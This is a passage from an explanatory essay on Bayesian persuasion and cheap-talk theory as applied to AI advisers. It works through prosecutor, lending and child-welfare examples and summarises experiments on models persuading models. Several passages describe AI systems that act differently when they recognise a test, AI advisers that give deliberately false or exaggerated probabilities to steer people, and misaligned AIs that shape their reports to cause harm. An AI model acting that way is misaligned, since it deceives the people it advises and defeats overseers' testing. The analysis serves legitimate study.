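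The best he can do at each prior forms a curve called the concave closure. It is the lowest curve that never bends upwards or falls below the original graph. In the courtroom it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0% to 50%, and is flat after that. So if 10% of defendants were guilty he could get 20% of them convicted, and if 45% were guilty he could get 90%. At any prior below 50%, the judge is right as often as if he had investigated nothing. From 50% upwards she convicts by default, so he has no reason to investigate. In general, an adviser gains from persuasion only where the concave closure lies above the original graph.

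An adviser also never needs more than a recommendation. Suppose a prosecutor's reports come in ten versions and six of them lead the judge to convict. He could replace those six with the single word "convict" and the other four with "acquit". Convicting was her best choice after each of the six, so it is still her best choice if she knows only that one of the six occurred. Economists call recommendations that a rational person would choose to follow "obedient". A recommendation is obedient if, for every alternative action,

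Σ P(state) × P(recommendation | state) × (payoff from following − payoff from the alternative) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the possible states. If f is the probability that an innocent defendant gets the recommendation "convict", the condition is 0.3 × 1 × 1 − 0.7 × f × 1 ≥ 0, so f can be at most 3/7. Because all these conditions are linear, a computer can find the best scheme for much larger problems by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

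A perfectly rational judge follows every one of these recommendations but gains nothing from them. So the fact that sensible, well-informed people follow an adviser's recommendations doesn't show that the advice helps.

### How much does the adviser reveal?

The shape of the adviser's payoff graph determines how much he reveals. If the graph is convex (bends upwards everywhere), he does best by revealing everything, because spreading her beliefs out as far as possible raises his average payoff. If it is concave (bends downwards everywhere), he does best by revealing nothing. The prosecutor's graph is a step, which is neither convex nor concave, and he does best by revealing only part of what he knows.

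Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the decision-maker has a limited number of options, the adviser almost always gains from some persuasion, provided there is something he would want her to know. A slightly worse belief usually doesn't change what she does, so he can offset some very good news with a little bad news that does him no harm.

Their example of a lobbyist shows that how much an adviser discloses depends on his aims. The lobbyist can fund a study to influence a politician. She wants to set a policy at its socially best level, ω (omega), a number between 0 and 1, so she chooses the level she expects to be best. The lobbyist's own ideal is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed target above 1 and α (alpha) is how closely his ideal follows the truth. Leaving out terms whose average no study can change, his payoff is (2α − 1) × (expected ω)². This is convex if α is above 1/2, so he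 funds a fully revealing study, and concave if α is below 1/2, so he funds nothing.

The target ω\* doesn't affect the lobbyist's choice of study. Even if he wants a policy far more extreme than the public interest could ever justify, he may still reveal everything. The politician's beliefs must average to her prior, so the study can't change the average policy. It can only make the policy follow the truth more closely, which he wants if his own ideal policy follows the truth closely enough.

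An adviser may reveal more or less as his aims get closer to the decision-maker's. In the lobbying example, he reveals more as α brings their aims closer, but in the courtroom he can reveal less. Suppose the judge becomes keener to convict and needs a probability of only 40%. Her aims are now closer to the prosecutor's, so he lets the investigation flag 45 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30. The probability of guilt after a "guilty" report is 30/75, or 40%, and she convicts 75% of defendants on weaker evidence than before. If she needed only 30%, he wouldn't investigate at all. The effect can go either way because an adviser gains more from informing someone who shares his aims, but also needs to reveal less to get his way.

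Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same reasoning to salespeople. A car dealer might tell some customers that a model is not for them, which makes his encouragement more credible to everyone else. In the dealer's best scheme, the customers he turns away are certain they should not buy, and the rest are only just convinced they should. The dealer keeps the whole benefit, so customers do no better on average than if he had told them nothing. Advice that sometimes goes against the adviser's immediate interest is therefore weak evidence that he is on the customer's side.

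### More than one listener

Economists call the broader subject information design, especially when there are several receivers or when the designer is acting for the public. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of the field by Kamenica (2019), describes a model of speed traps by the economist Edward Lazear. In an example with invented numbers, ten police officers can each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road, speeding is worth $20 a mile to drivers, and the fine is $100. If the officers choose their miles at random, the expected fine is $10 per mile and drivers speed on the whole road. If they always patrol the same ten miles, drivers slow down only there. But if the police announce that they will patrol at random within a particular 50-mile stretch, the expected fine there is $20 per mile, which is just enough to make drivers slow down for all 50 miles.

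The method extends easily to several receivers if everyone sees the same message, or if nobody is affected by what the others do. It is harder to apply when an adviser sends private messages to people whose decisions affect one another. A bidder in an auction, for example, cares what her rivals know, so her beliefs about the object for sale don't alone determine her bid. The adviser can still send each person a recommendation, but each must want to follow it assuming the others follow theirs. Navigation apps face this kind of problem, and Kamenica notes that Google could reduce congestion by giving drivers imprecise information about traffic.

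### Can anyone hold the adviser to the scheme?

All of this assumes commitment, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide into three parts in *Information Bargaining*: the adviser chooses the scheme before learning the truth, tells the decision-maker honestly what the scheme is, and then sticks to it. The prosecutor is tempted to break the last part, because when the report comes back "innocent", he would rather say "guilty". If the judge thought he could do this, she would ignore him and acquit everyone.

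Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the commitment assumption is more realistic than it seems. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Drug companies must submit the design of a trial to regulators before it starts, and schools publish their grading policies. The outcome would be the same even if the prosecutor could withhold results, as long as the judge knew which investigation he had run and could verify what he reported. Even where the assumption fails, the model gives an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve, because no adviser can do better without commitment than with it.

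Partial commitment can also be enough. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) analyses an adviser who has to stick to the scheme only some of the time, when the decision-maker can't tell which times those are. Suppose the prosecutor is free to say anything in 3/7 of cases, and always says "guilty" in those. If he investigates perfectly and reports truthfully in the other 4/7, innocent defendants get a "guilty" report with probability 3/7, exactly as in his best scheme. He therefore loses nothing as long as he is bound at least 4/7 of the time (about 57%). Below that, a "guilty" report leaves the probability of guilt under 50%, and he can't persuade her.

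Other economists have studied advisers who can secretly gather more evidence and choose what to show. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, find that such an adviser can still get his full-commitment payoff if he can always run at least one experiment and the decision-maker can punish him for withholding results. In the courtroom, she could punish him by acquitting. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), he may get less than that payoff if she is unsure whether he could have run extra experiments and he would earn less by revealing everything. The next section covers advisers who can say whatever they like.

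An AI system fits the commitment assumption better than most human advisers in one respect. As long as its weights (the numbers set in training) and its instructions stay the same, its answers to a given kind of question follow a stable pattern, which testers can measure before anyone relies on it. If an AI read case files and wrongly reported "guilty" for 3/7 of innocent defendants, a test on 1,000 innocent defendants, which nobody could run on a human prosecutor, would usually estimate that rate to within about three percentage points.

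In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, Zhang and Li (2026) work out conditions under which such testing would be enough for recommendation platforms that follow a fixed policy only part of the time. A trusted certifier publishes a sample of recommendations together with the truth in each case, so users can learn how closely the recommendations match the truth without working out the policy behind them. The platform must have no influence over the sample, and it must not change between the test and real use. A chatbot can easily fail the second condition, because its owner can replace the weights or add hidden instructions overnight, and a system that recognised tests could behave differently in them.

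Testing a misaligned adviser to measure its error rate doesn't make its advice any more useful either. The judge already knows the prosecutor's rate of false alarms exactly, and she still gains nothing from his investigation. A self-interested adviser may be persuasive only because his error rate is published. If the judge didn't know the prosecutor's, she might well ignore him.

### How real people differ from the judge

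Advice can't make a rational person worse off on average if she knows the signalling scheme, but few chatbot users know how the chatbot chooses what to tell them. Suppose the judge believes that the investigation flags 3/7 of innocent defendants when it really flags all of them. She then convicts everyone and is right only 30% of the time. Such mistakes are plausible. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who never learned the right answers found a consistently wrong assistant as persuasive as a consistently right one.

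People also start from different beliefs. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies this problem in general form. If the prosecutor designs his investigation for a prior of 30% but the judge's prior is 20%, a "guilty" report raises her belief to only 37% and she acquits everyone. To persuade her, he would have to report "guilty" for only 25% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. The best scheme gives the decision-maker just enough evidence to change her decision, so an adviser who is unsure of her prior has a reason to provide stronger evidence.

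The same is true if she doesn't update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the judge gives evidence half the weight it deserves (β = 0.5 in the model of overlapping evidence). A prosecutor who knows this can flag only about 18% (9/49) of innocent defendants. She convicts 43% of all defendants and is right in 87% of cases, far more often than a rational judge. If she gives evidence double weight, he can flag 65% of innocent defendants, and she is right in only 54% of cases. Under-trust can therefore force a self-interested adviser to provide more information if he has to commit to a scheme. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) extends the courtroom example to a prosecutor who persuades in two steps, and finds that he is worse off if the judge gives too much weight to her prior.

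A judge could get the same protection deliberately by announcing that she will convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 90%. If the prosecutor believed her, he would flag only about three innocent defendants out of 70, and she would be right 97% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a receiver who could credibly threaten to acquit whenever any doubt remained would get full disclosure. Lin and colleagues centre their criticism on this point. They think much of the adviser's power comes from moving first, and they expect receivers who know his aims to bargain over the scheme unless something guarantees him the first move. A hospital or court system buying an AI tool could perhaps bargain this way, though one person using a chatbot can't do much.

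Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that their model describes only rational people. They suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its targets in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

### Tests with people

Fréchette and colleagues tested the theory on 384 students at New York University and published the results in *Econometrica* in 2022. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for guessing the ball's colour, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender chose how often to send each message for each colour. With full commitment, the sender's best scheme is to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A rational receiver then guesses red two-thirds of the time, and is right as often as if she had heard nothing.

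The researchers varied how often the sender's scheme was binding (20%, 80% or 100% of the time) and whether senders could lie. In some sessions senders could say anything, while in others they could stay silent about the ball's colour but not misstate it. The table shows how informative the senders were, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A value of 0 means no useful information and 1 means full disclosure.

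| How often the scheme was binding | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements allowed: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False statements allowed: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| False statements impossible: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| False statements impossible: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, more commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. It made messages believable from senders who could lie, but it let senders who couldn't lie stay silent about some red balls without the receiver treating silence as proof of a blue ball.

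But the changes were smaller than predicted, especially when lying was impossible. In theory, a sender with full commitment can steer a rational receiver equally well whether or not false statements are banned. In the experiment, senders who couldn't lie were more than twice as informative (0.77 compared with 0.34). The researchers see this as a new argument for making it harder to misreport information. It also suggests that an adviser who never lies may be less dangerous in practice than the theory implies, though the senders were students using a slider, and other advisers may behave differently.

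Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which senders behave as if they had no commitment at all. When lying was allowed and the scheme was binding 80% of the time, 30% of the observed strategies were commitment-blind. These senders said "red" whatever the colour, which told the receiver nothing. Another 46% of strategies were close to the theory's best scheme. When lying was impossible, commitment-blind senders revealed almost everything, so the same mistake led them to reveal too much instead of too little. A company that tests thousands of versions of an AI adviser against its sales figures is unlikely to make that mistake for long.

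Receivers were not perfectly rational either. They guessed red more often as the evidence for red grew stronger, but as a group they did not switch sharply to red when its probability passed 50%. Against such receivers, a sender who could lie and had full commitment would still have earned more by disclosing partially than by revealing everything or nothing. The most profitable scheme had an informativeness of 0.60, somewhat above the 0.50 that is best against rational receivers.

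An earlier experiment suggests that senders find the task harder than receivers do. In pilot sessions for Nguyen's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2017), senders seemed to pick their schemes at random, so Nguyen gave them only four to choose from. The main experiment had 84 participants, who played 80 paid rounds and received feedback on how well each scheme had done. Lu (2017) reports in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"* that receivers made the best possible guess more than 90% of the time. Fréchette and colleagues write that a large share of Nguyen's senders also chose well, given how receivers behaved, and revealed only part of what they could.

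### Tests with language models

Some language models can work out good schemes by themselves. Lin and colleagues gave several of them persuasion and bargaining problems with known solutions, and OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 solved them reliably. Researchers have also studied whether models can use such schemes in ordinary language, mostly by having models persuade other models.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one model try to persuade another to accept 475 debatable claims, and recorded the second model's position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive of the seven models tested, moved a small Llama model by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. The averages for GPT-4o were 0.06 and 0.62. The researchers also trained a very small model by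 rewarding it for successful persuasion, which raised its three-round average from 0.21 to 0.38.

These results show that models can persuade models, but they are a loose test of the theory. The persuader never told the receiver its signalling scheme, so the receiver could not apply Bayes' rule to the messages. The receivers probably weren't rational in the theory's sense either. A rational receiver's beliefs average to its prior, so if the seven positions are evenly spaced steps in how likely it thinks the claim is, its average position can't rise by a full point. DeepSeek-R1 raised the average by more than that. The choice of receiver also mattered more than the choice of persuader. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points on average, over six times as far as it moved Llama. The 45 people in the study only judged whether the receiving model's reactions were reasonable,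 so the results are little evidence of how far a model would move a person.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried having the persuader explain the scheme in the conversation. Their persuader tells the receiver how often someone in the persuader's position would be honest about bad news, describes the situation and explains why accepting the proposal is the best choice. In 1,000 scenarios where the persuader was given the relevant probabilities and payoffs, receiving models accepted 98% of proposals when the message included explicit calculations and 85% when it made the same case in everyday language. They accepted 38% when the persuader used ordinary rhetoric and 21% when it had only simple instructions.

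However, the persuader's statement that it is honest is not a commitment, because it could be lying about that too, so a rational receiver would have little reason to believe it. The researchers also tested whether receivers followed the reasoning by changing the calculations in 100 scenarios. Receivers that had been taught the theory accepted 80% of proposals when the calculations were correct and 56% when they were wrong, so errors did affect their decisions. But they accepted 75% when the calculations were irrelevant to the decision, and with 100 scenarios, the five-point difference between correct and irrelevant calculations could easily be chance.

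He and colleagues also asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers preferred the messages based on Bayesian persuasion 63% of the time, although they had no decision of their own to make. Some said the calculations gave a message "a sense of authority", even when they had not fully checked them.

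## What can an adviser achieve without binding itself in advance?

The prosecutor in the previous section could persuade the judge only because he had to report what his investigation found. But an adviser who is free to say anything can still be worth listening to if his aims are close enough to the listener's. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and nobody can check it.

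In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that an adviser who has not bound himself in advance can credibly give only a rough idea of what he knows, and that this idea gets rougher as his aims move further from the listener's.

### Why the listener can't believe exact advice

Suppose a financial adviser knows what percentage of her savings a client should put in stocks. The client knows only that every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. He earns commission on stocks, so he wants her to invest ten percentage points more than is best for her, and she knows this. In the model, the right figure is ω (omega), a number between 0 and 1, and the amount she invests is a. Their payoffs are:

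client: −(a − ω)²

adviser: −(a − ω − b)²

The adviser's bias, b, is 0.1 in this example. Both want her to invest more when ω is higher, but he always wants her to invest b more than she wants to.

If she believed whatever figure he gave, he would say 60 when the right figure was 50. If she allowed for this by subtracting ten, he would say 70. However much she subtracts, he gains by adding ten more than that. So exact advice can't be part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

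However, he can credibly tell her whether the figure is low or high if they both understand "low" to mean below 30. She then invests the midpoint of the range he indicates, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the right figure is exactly 30, he wants her to invest 40, which is 25 points away from both. Saying "low" therefore gets him closer to what he wants whenever the figure is below 30, and saying "high" does so whenever it is above 30, so he tells the truth even though nothing obliges him to.

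A dividing line at 50 would not work. She would invest either 25 or 75, and if the right figure were 45, he would want 55, which is closer to 75 than to 25, so he would falsely say "high". The upper range has to be wide enough that exaggerating would make her invest more than even he wants.

With two ranges, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b. With more, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, as derived in a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. When b is 0.1, three ranges can't fit, because the second and third would have to be 40 and 80 points longer than the first. In general, N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The client's typical error is the square root of her average squared error.

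| Adviser's bias | Number of ranges | Dividing lines | Client's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 2, 9, 19, 33, 51, 74 | 6 points |
| 4 points | 4 | 1, 18, 51 | 11 points |
| 8 points | 3 | 1, 35 | 16 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 30 | 18 points |
| 20 points | 2 | 10 | 25 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 | none | 29 points |

If the adviser's bias is 25 points or more, he can't convey any information to the investor, and she invests 50 whatever he says. A smaller bias hurts her by making his advice vaguer, but it doesn't make her invest too much on average. With a bias of ten points, for example, she invests 15 in 30% of cases and 65 in the other 70%, which still averages 50.

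The vagueness hurts the adviser too. His average loss is 0.041 when he reports one of two ranges, but it would be 0.010 if he could bind himself to tell the exact truth. Such an adviser would therefore welcome a way for others to verify his honesty.

### Equilibria in which nobody listens

However close their aims are, there is also what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's words carry no information and the client ignores them. She is right to ignore uninformative words, and if she ignores them, he has no reason to make them informative. When the bias allows an equilibrium with several ranges, there is also one with each smaller number of ranges.

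Both sides do better with more ranges, so Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to focus on the equilibrium with the most. But the basic theory doesn't guarantee that an adviser and a client will reach it. (Their original proof that these equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired. The result itself was correct.)

An adviser who only wants to make a sale can say nothing credible about a single product, but he can credibly say which of two is better if he earns the same from either, because he has no reason to lie. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which the value of each product to the buyer and the value of buying nothing are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without advice, she buys half the time. If the seller names the better product, its expected value to her is 2/3, so she buys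 two-thirds of the time, and both are better off. If one product paid him a larger commission, though, she could no longer take his word for it.

### Language models in the adviser's role

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the right figure (ω), its bias (b) and the payoffs, and asked for a short message to the receiver. The models mostly stated the right figure plus their bias, rather than a range. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of the figures they gave were within 0.002 of ω + b. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Human advisers in laboratory games also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

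Some models could work out the ranges once the researchers told them how many the best equilibrium had. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84–99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Four older models without extended reasoning almost never named one.

But the receiver was a statistical program that had learned how the messages related to the truth, so it subtracted the bias. A person who took the messages at face value would have settled on ω + b, the figure the adviser wanted. Against the program, giving ranges would have earned the models less than revealing the exact figure. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore note that the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness earned them more.

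### Controlling a person with fixed habits

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) ask how far an algorithm can control someone's decisions through recommendations alone. If the person responds to recommendations in a fixed way that the designer knows, the algorithm can control their decisions completely.

In their main example, a loan manager is too cautious about applicants who will probably repay. An algorithm estimates that one applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, but if it reports 0.8, she acts as if the chance were 0.67. Xu and Dean describe this habit with a formula from psychology, which is simplest in terms of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't):

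odds she acts on = δ × (odds the algorithm reports)^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how sensitive she is to differences in probability, and δ (delta) measures how much she favours the applicant. For this manager, γ is 0.5 and δ is 1, so she acts on the square root of the reported odds. If the algorithm reports a chance of 0.8, which is odds of 4, she acts on odds of 2, a chance of 0.67. To make her act on odds of 4, the algorithm has to report odds of 16, a chance of 0.94.

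The same method can cancel out favouritism. Xu and Dean describe a judge who is more lenient to women when deciding on pretrial release. If a woman and a man should both get a decision of 0.4, on a scale where higher is more favourable, the algorithm has to recommend 0.27 for her and 0.64 for him.

Control is complete if, for every case, some recommendation leads to the decision the designer wants. It fails if, for example, the manager never treats a certain group's chance of repaying as higher than 0.7, whatever the algorithm reports. Xu and Dean also assume that the algorithm knows the right decision exactly and that the human knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. Both assumptions make control easier than it would be in a real bank.

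The designer can learn the manager's habits from her past decisions, even if the algorithm reported only the truth at the time. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

log(odds she acts on) = log δ + γ × log(odds the algorithm reports)

Two points determine a line, so a designer could work out γ and δ from two of the manager's decisions. Suppose two applicants look the same to her, but the algorithm has more data and reports 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. If she acts on 0.5 and 0.67, the slope of the line gives γ = 0.5 and its height gives δ = 1. Real people are less consistent, so a designer would need many more decisions, but a bank that tested the algorithm during this period would find all its reports honest.

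Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried something similar on real people. They used thousands of responses to train a model of how people use advice on four two-choice tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or identifying a city from a photograph. They used the model to decide how much to exaggerate the adviser's confidence, without changing the recommended answer. People who saw the exaggerated confidence gave better final answers. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

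### What happens when she notices

Xu and Dean also consider a manager who understands probabilities but wants to be more generous than the algorithm's designer does. Suppose she wants to double every applicant's odds. If the algorithm truthfully reports a probability of 0.5, she acts on 0.67. The designer responds by halving the reported odds, so the algorithm reports 0.33 and she acts on 0.5, as the designer wants.

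When she works this out, she starts multiplying the reported odds by four. The algorithm then has to report 0.2 to make her act on 0.5, and after another round, 0.11. Over time, the reports for nearly all applicants fall towards zero and stop distinguishing between them.

If both sides anticipate this from the start, they are playing Crawford and Sobel's game again. The algorithm can credibly report only a range, and if the two sides' aims differ enough, its report gives her no useful information. Here the human is the biased side, but the gap between their aims limits communication whichever side is biased.

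Xu and Dean don't explain how a manager would notice that she is being steered. If she rarely finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done, she may be as slow to become wary as the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned the right answers. The model of fixed habits could therefore describe her well for a long time.

### When to leave the decision to a person

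An organisation can take a decision away from someone instead of steering her. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies when it should. A principal, the party responsible for the outcome, designs an algorithm, sees its prediction, and then either makes the decision or leaves it to a person who has extra information but different aims. The person knows how the algorithm works and the principal can't change it later, so this is a model of persuasion with commitment rather than cheap talk.

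Xu's example comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. High scores automatically lead to further action, and social workers decide the other cases. Xu imagines a social worker who investigates too rarely because investigating takes effort.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the model works. Suppose the agency counts a missed case of maltreatment as 7 units of harm and a needless investigation as 3, so it wants an investigation if the probability of maltreatment is at least 30%. The worker investigates only if the probability is at least 50%. She also forms her own impression of each family, either worrying or reassuring, and this impression is right 80% of the time.

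The agency should leave the decision to her only if it would agree with her choice after either impression. Suppose the algorithm's estimate of the probability is 26%. A worrying impression raises it to 58% and a reassuring one lowers it to 8%. Both she and the agency would investigate at 58% but not at 8%, so the agency should let her decide. But if the algorithm's estimate is 70%, a reassuring impression lowers the probability only to 37%. At 37% she would close the case but the agency would not, so the agency should order the investigation itself.

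A rule that a human must make every decision can therefore do harm. Of 200 reports with a 70% probability of maltreatment, 140 involve it. If the agency investigates them all, 60 investigations are needless, for a total harm of 180. If the worker decides, she misses 28 cases and investigates 12 other reports needlessly, for a total harm of 232. Xu gives the European Union's AI Act as an example, because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. That is a strict reading, since someone can oversee a system without making every decision.

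A better-informed worker doesn't always reduce harm either. If her impressions were right only 60% of the time, she would investigate all 200 of these reports whatever her impressions, and the harm would be 180. At 80% accuracy, the harm rises to 232, because she trusts her reassuring impressions enough to close cases that the agency would investigate. At 90%, it falls to 116, because her reassuring impressions are accurate enough that the agency would close those cases too.

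### When a more accurate algorithm does harm

Suppose the agency receives 1,000 reports, of which 260 involve maltreatment. Its best algorithm can sort them into 200 with a 70% probability of maltreatment and 800 with a 15% probability. The table compares three designs, assuming that after each prediction the agency makes the best choice between deciding and delegating.

| | Missed cases | Needless investigations | Total harm |
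|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 52 | 148 | 808 |
| Algorithm that identifies all 200 high-risk reports | 120 | 60 | 1,020 |
| Algorithm that flags a random half of them | 38 | 172 | 782 |

The most informative algorithm does the most harm, even though it reduces total mistakes from 200 to 180. When the worker learns that a report is low-risk, even a worrying impression raises the probability only to 41%. She therefore closes all 800 low-risk cases, although the agency would want her to investigate the worrying ones.

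If the algorithm flags only 100 of the high-risk reports, the other 100 stay among the unflagged reports. The probability for an unflagged report is then 21%, and a worrying impression raises it to 52%, so she keeps investigating when she is worried. Xu finds that when the most informative algorithm is not the best one, the best design usually gives as much information as possible in one direction and less in the other. Here a flag is strong evidence of maltreatment, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a child is safe.

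Xu suggests that misaligned aims could explain why algorithmic advice has often disappointed in courts and hospitals. But under-trust, double counting and fear of blame could also explain this, and Xu doesn't test the model against data.

### Is it right to steer a biased decision-maker?

Steering is easiest to defend when the decision-maker's plain mistake harms someone else. The manager who reads 0.8 as 0.67 may turn away people who would repay, and she gains nothing by it. Reporting 0.94 instead helps the applicants and the bank, and helps her do what she was already trying to do. If she favours her own ethnic group, the other applicants' claim to equal treatment outweighs her preference, and the bank is entitled to set its own lending policy.

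But the algorithm achieves this by giving a false number. A colleague who understands probabilities and later reads the file will think the applicant is safer than he is. The woman in the pretrial example could reasonably object to being rated at 0.27 on the record when an equally deserving man is rated at 0.64.

Xu and Dean themselves worry about "accountability laundering", in which the human appears to decide and takes the blame while the designer gets the decisions it wants. The method can also be used for bad causes, because the designer defines the "ideal decision". A lender could use it to push its managers to approve loans that are profitable for the lender and ruinous for the borrower.

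It is also hard to tell which patterns in someone's decisions are biases. A pattern may come from a mistake or a prejudice, but may also reflect a legitimate value or something the person knows and the algorithm doesn't. An algorithm built to cancel out the Virginia judges' departures from the risk scores would also have cancelled their leniency towards young defendants. Xu and Dean avoid part of this problem by assuming that the human has no private information, but they accept that separating bias from knowledge is difficult in practice.

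One compromise is for the adviser to choose which facts to emphasise without falsifying any. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that this may lead to reasonable decisions even if the two sides' aims partly conflict and they don't fully trust each other. But the prosecutor's evidence was worthless to the judge even though he falsified nothing.

A better test may be whether the steering would still work if the person knew about it. A manager who wants to judge repayment correctly could agree to have the algorithm adjust its numbers for her, much as people agree to wear glasses. The flagging algorithm also passes, because the social worker in Xu's model knows exactly how it works. However, Xu warns that real users might stop trusting an algorithm they found to be strategic. A prejudiced manager who learned of the adjustment would undo it. The bank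 would do better to take those decisions away from her openly and take responsibility for them.

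## What does it cost to trust a misaligned adviser?

Even a thoroughly misaligned adviser can't leave a rational person worse off on average than having no adviser. After each message she picks the option with the best expected result, and she can still choose the one she would have picked without advice.

This floor holds only if she knows the adviser's signalling scheme and the advice does not change what her options are worth to her, as it did for judges who feared blame for overriding a recommendation. When both conditions are met, she can be unlucky in a single case, but she loses on average only if she makes a mistake. When the adviser is misaligned, her most likely mistake is misjudging it.

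### How much trust is enough?

Suppose a product suits 30% of customers. An aligned adviser tells each customer the truth, and a misaligned one always says "it suits you". A share q of advisers is aligned, and the customer can't tell which kind she has.

If she never buys, she is right 70% of the time. If she follows the advice, she is right whenever the product suits her, and also when it doesn't suit her and her adviser is aligned:

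share of correct decisions = 0.3 + 0.7q

This reaches 0.7 when q is 4/7, or about 57%, so following the advice is worthwhile only if at least that share of advisers is aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. The chance that the product suits her after she hears "it suits you" is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7q), which reaches 50% at q = 4/7.

| Aligned advisers | Follows the advice | Never buys | Can tell the advisers apart |
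|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| 57% | 70% | 70% | 87% |
| 90% | 93% | 70% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

She can lose accuracy by trusting advisers too much or too little. If only 30% of advisers are aligned and she trusts them all, she is right 51% of the time, compared with 70% if she ignores them. If 90% are aligned and she ignores them all, she is right 70% of the time, compared with 93% if she trusts them. The last column shows what she could gain by identifying the misaligned advisers and ignoring only those.

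The threshold also depends on the product and the stakes. If a product suits a share p of customers, and p is below one half, she needs q to be at least (1 − 2p)/(1 − p). The threshold is 89% for a product that suits one customer in ten, but only 18% for one that suits 45%. If a bad purchase hurts her three times as much as missing a good one, the threshold for the original product rises from 57% to 86%. It can therefore make sense for her to trust an adviser about a cheap purchase but not to trust the same adviser about an expensive one.

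### Limiting what the adviser can do

Organisations can protect themselves by limiting what an adviser knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, model a hospital that doesn't know whether its AI is aligned but chooses which facts about patients the AI sees. The hospital scores 1 for each treated patient who benefits, −1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and 0 for each untreated patient. It knows how many patients would benefit from treatment but not which ones. The AI reports how these facts relate to benefit, and the hospital treats any group in which the AI reports that at least half would benefit. A misaligned AI chooses its report to do as much harm as possible, but the hospital will catch it if the report contradicts the hospital's records.

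If 30% of patients would benefit, an aligned AI can at best pick exactly those patients, for an average score of 0.3, and a misaligned AI can at worst pick a different 30%, for −0.3. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the hospital should give the AI full scope if the chance of misalignment is below one half, and no information if it is higher. The same rule holds whenever fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of each known group of patients would benefit.

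The hospital can tolerate more misalignment than the customer can, because it sees the AI's claims about all its patients together, so the AI can't say that everyone needs treatment. A single customer sees only her own recommendation, so a salesperson can tell everyone to buy. That does more damage, since selling to everyone would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on the hospital's scale.

Records protect the hospital less when the share of patients who would benefit is closer to half. Suppose 40% would benefit, and they are exactly the patients with some trait that the AI can see. The AI reports that none of these patients would benefit and that two-thirds of the others would. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the records, and the hospital needlessly treats the 60% of patients without the trait.

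Full trust is then best only if the chance of misalignment is below one third. Between one third and one half, the hospital should show the AI a trait that just under 20% of patients have. The AI can't claim that half of the remaining patients would benefit, because that would be more than 40% of all patients. It can therefore mislead the hospital about at most a fifth of patients. This limit also means the hospital gets less benefit if the AI is aligned.

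These results describe an adviser that is either perfectly helpful or intends harm. Most misaligned advisers would only be trying to make a sale, and would recommend the right treatment if it paid as well as the wrong one.

### The most a rational person can gain

The floor means that a rational, informed person can't lose on average, but in the courtroom example she didn't gain either. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much she could gain when the adviser knows the answers to many questions at once.

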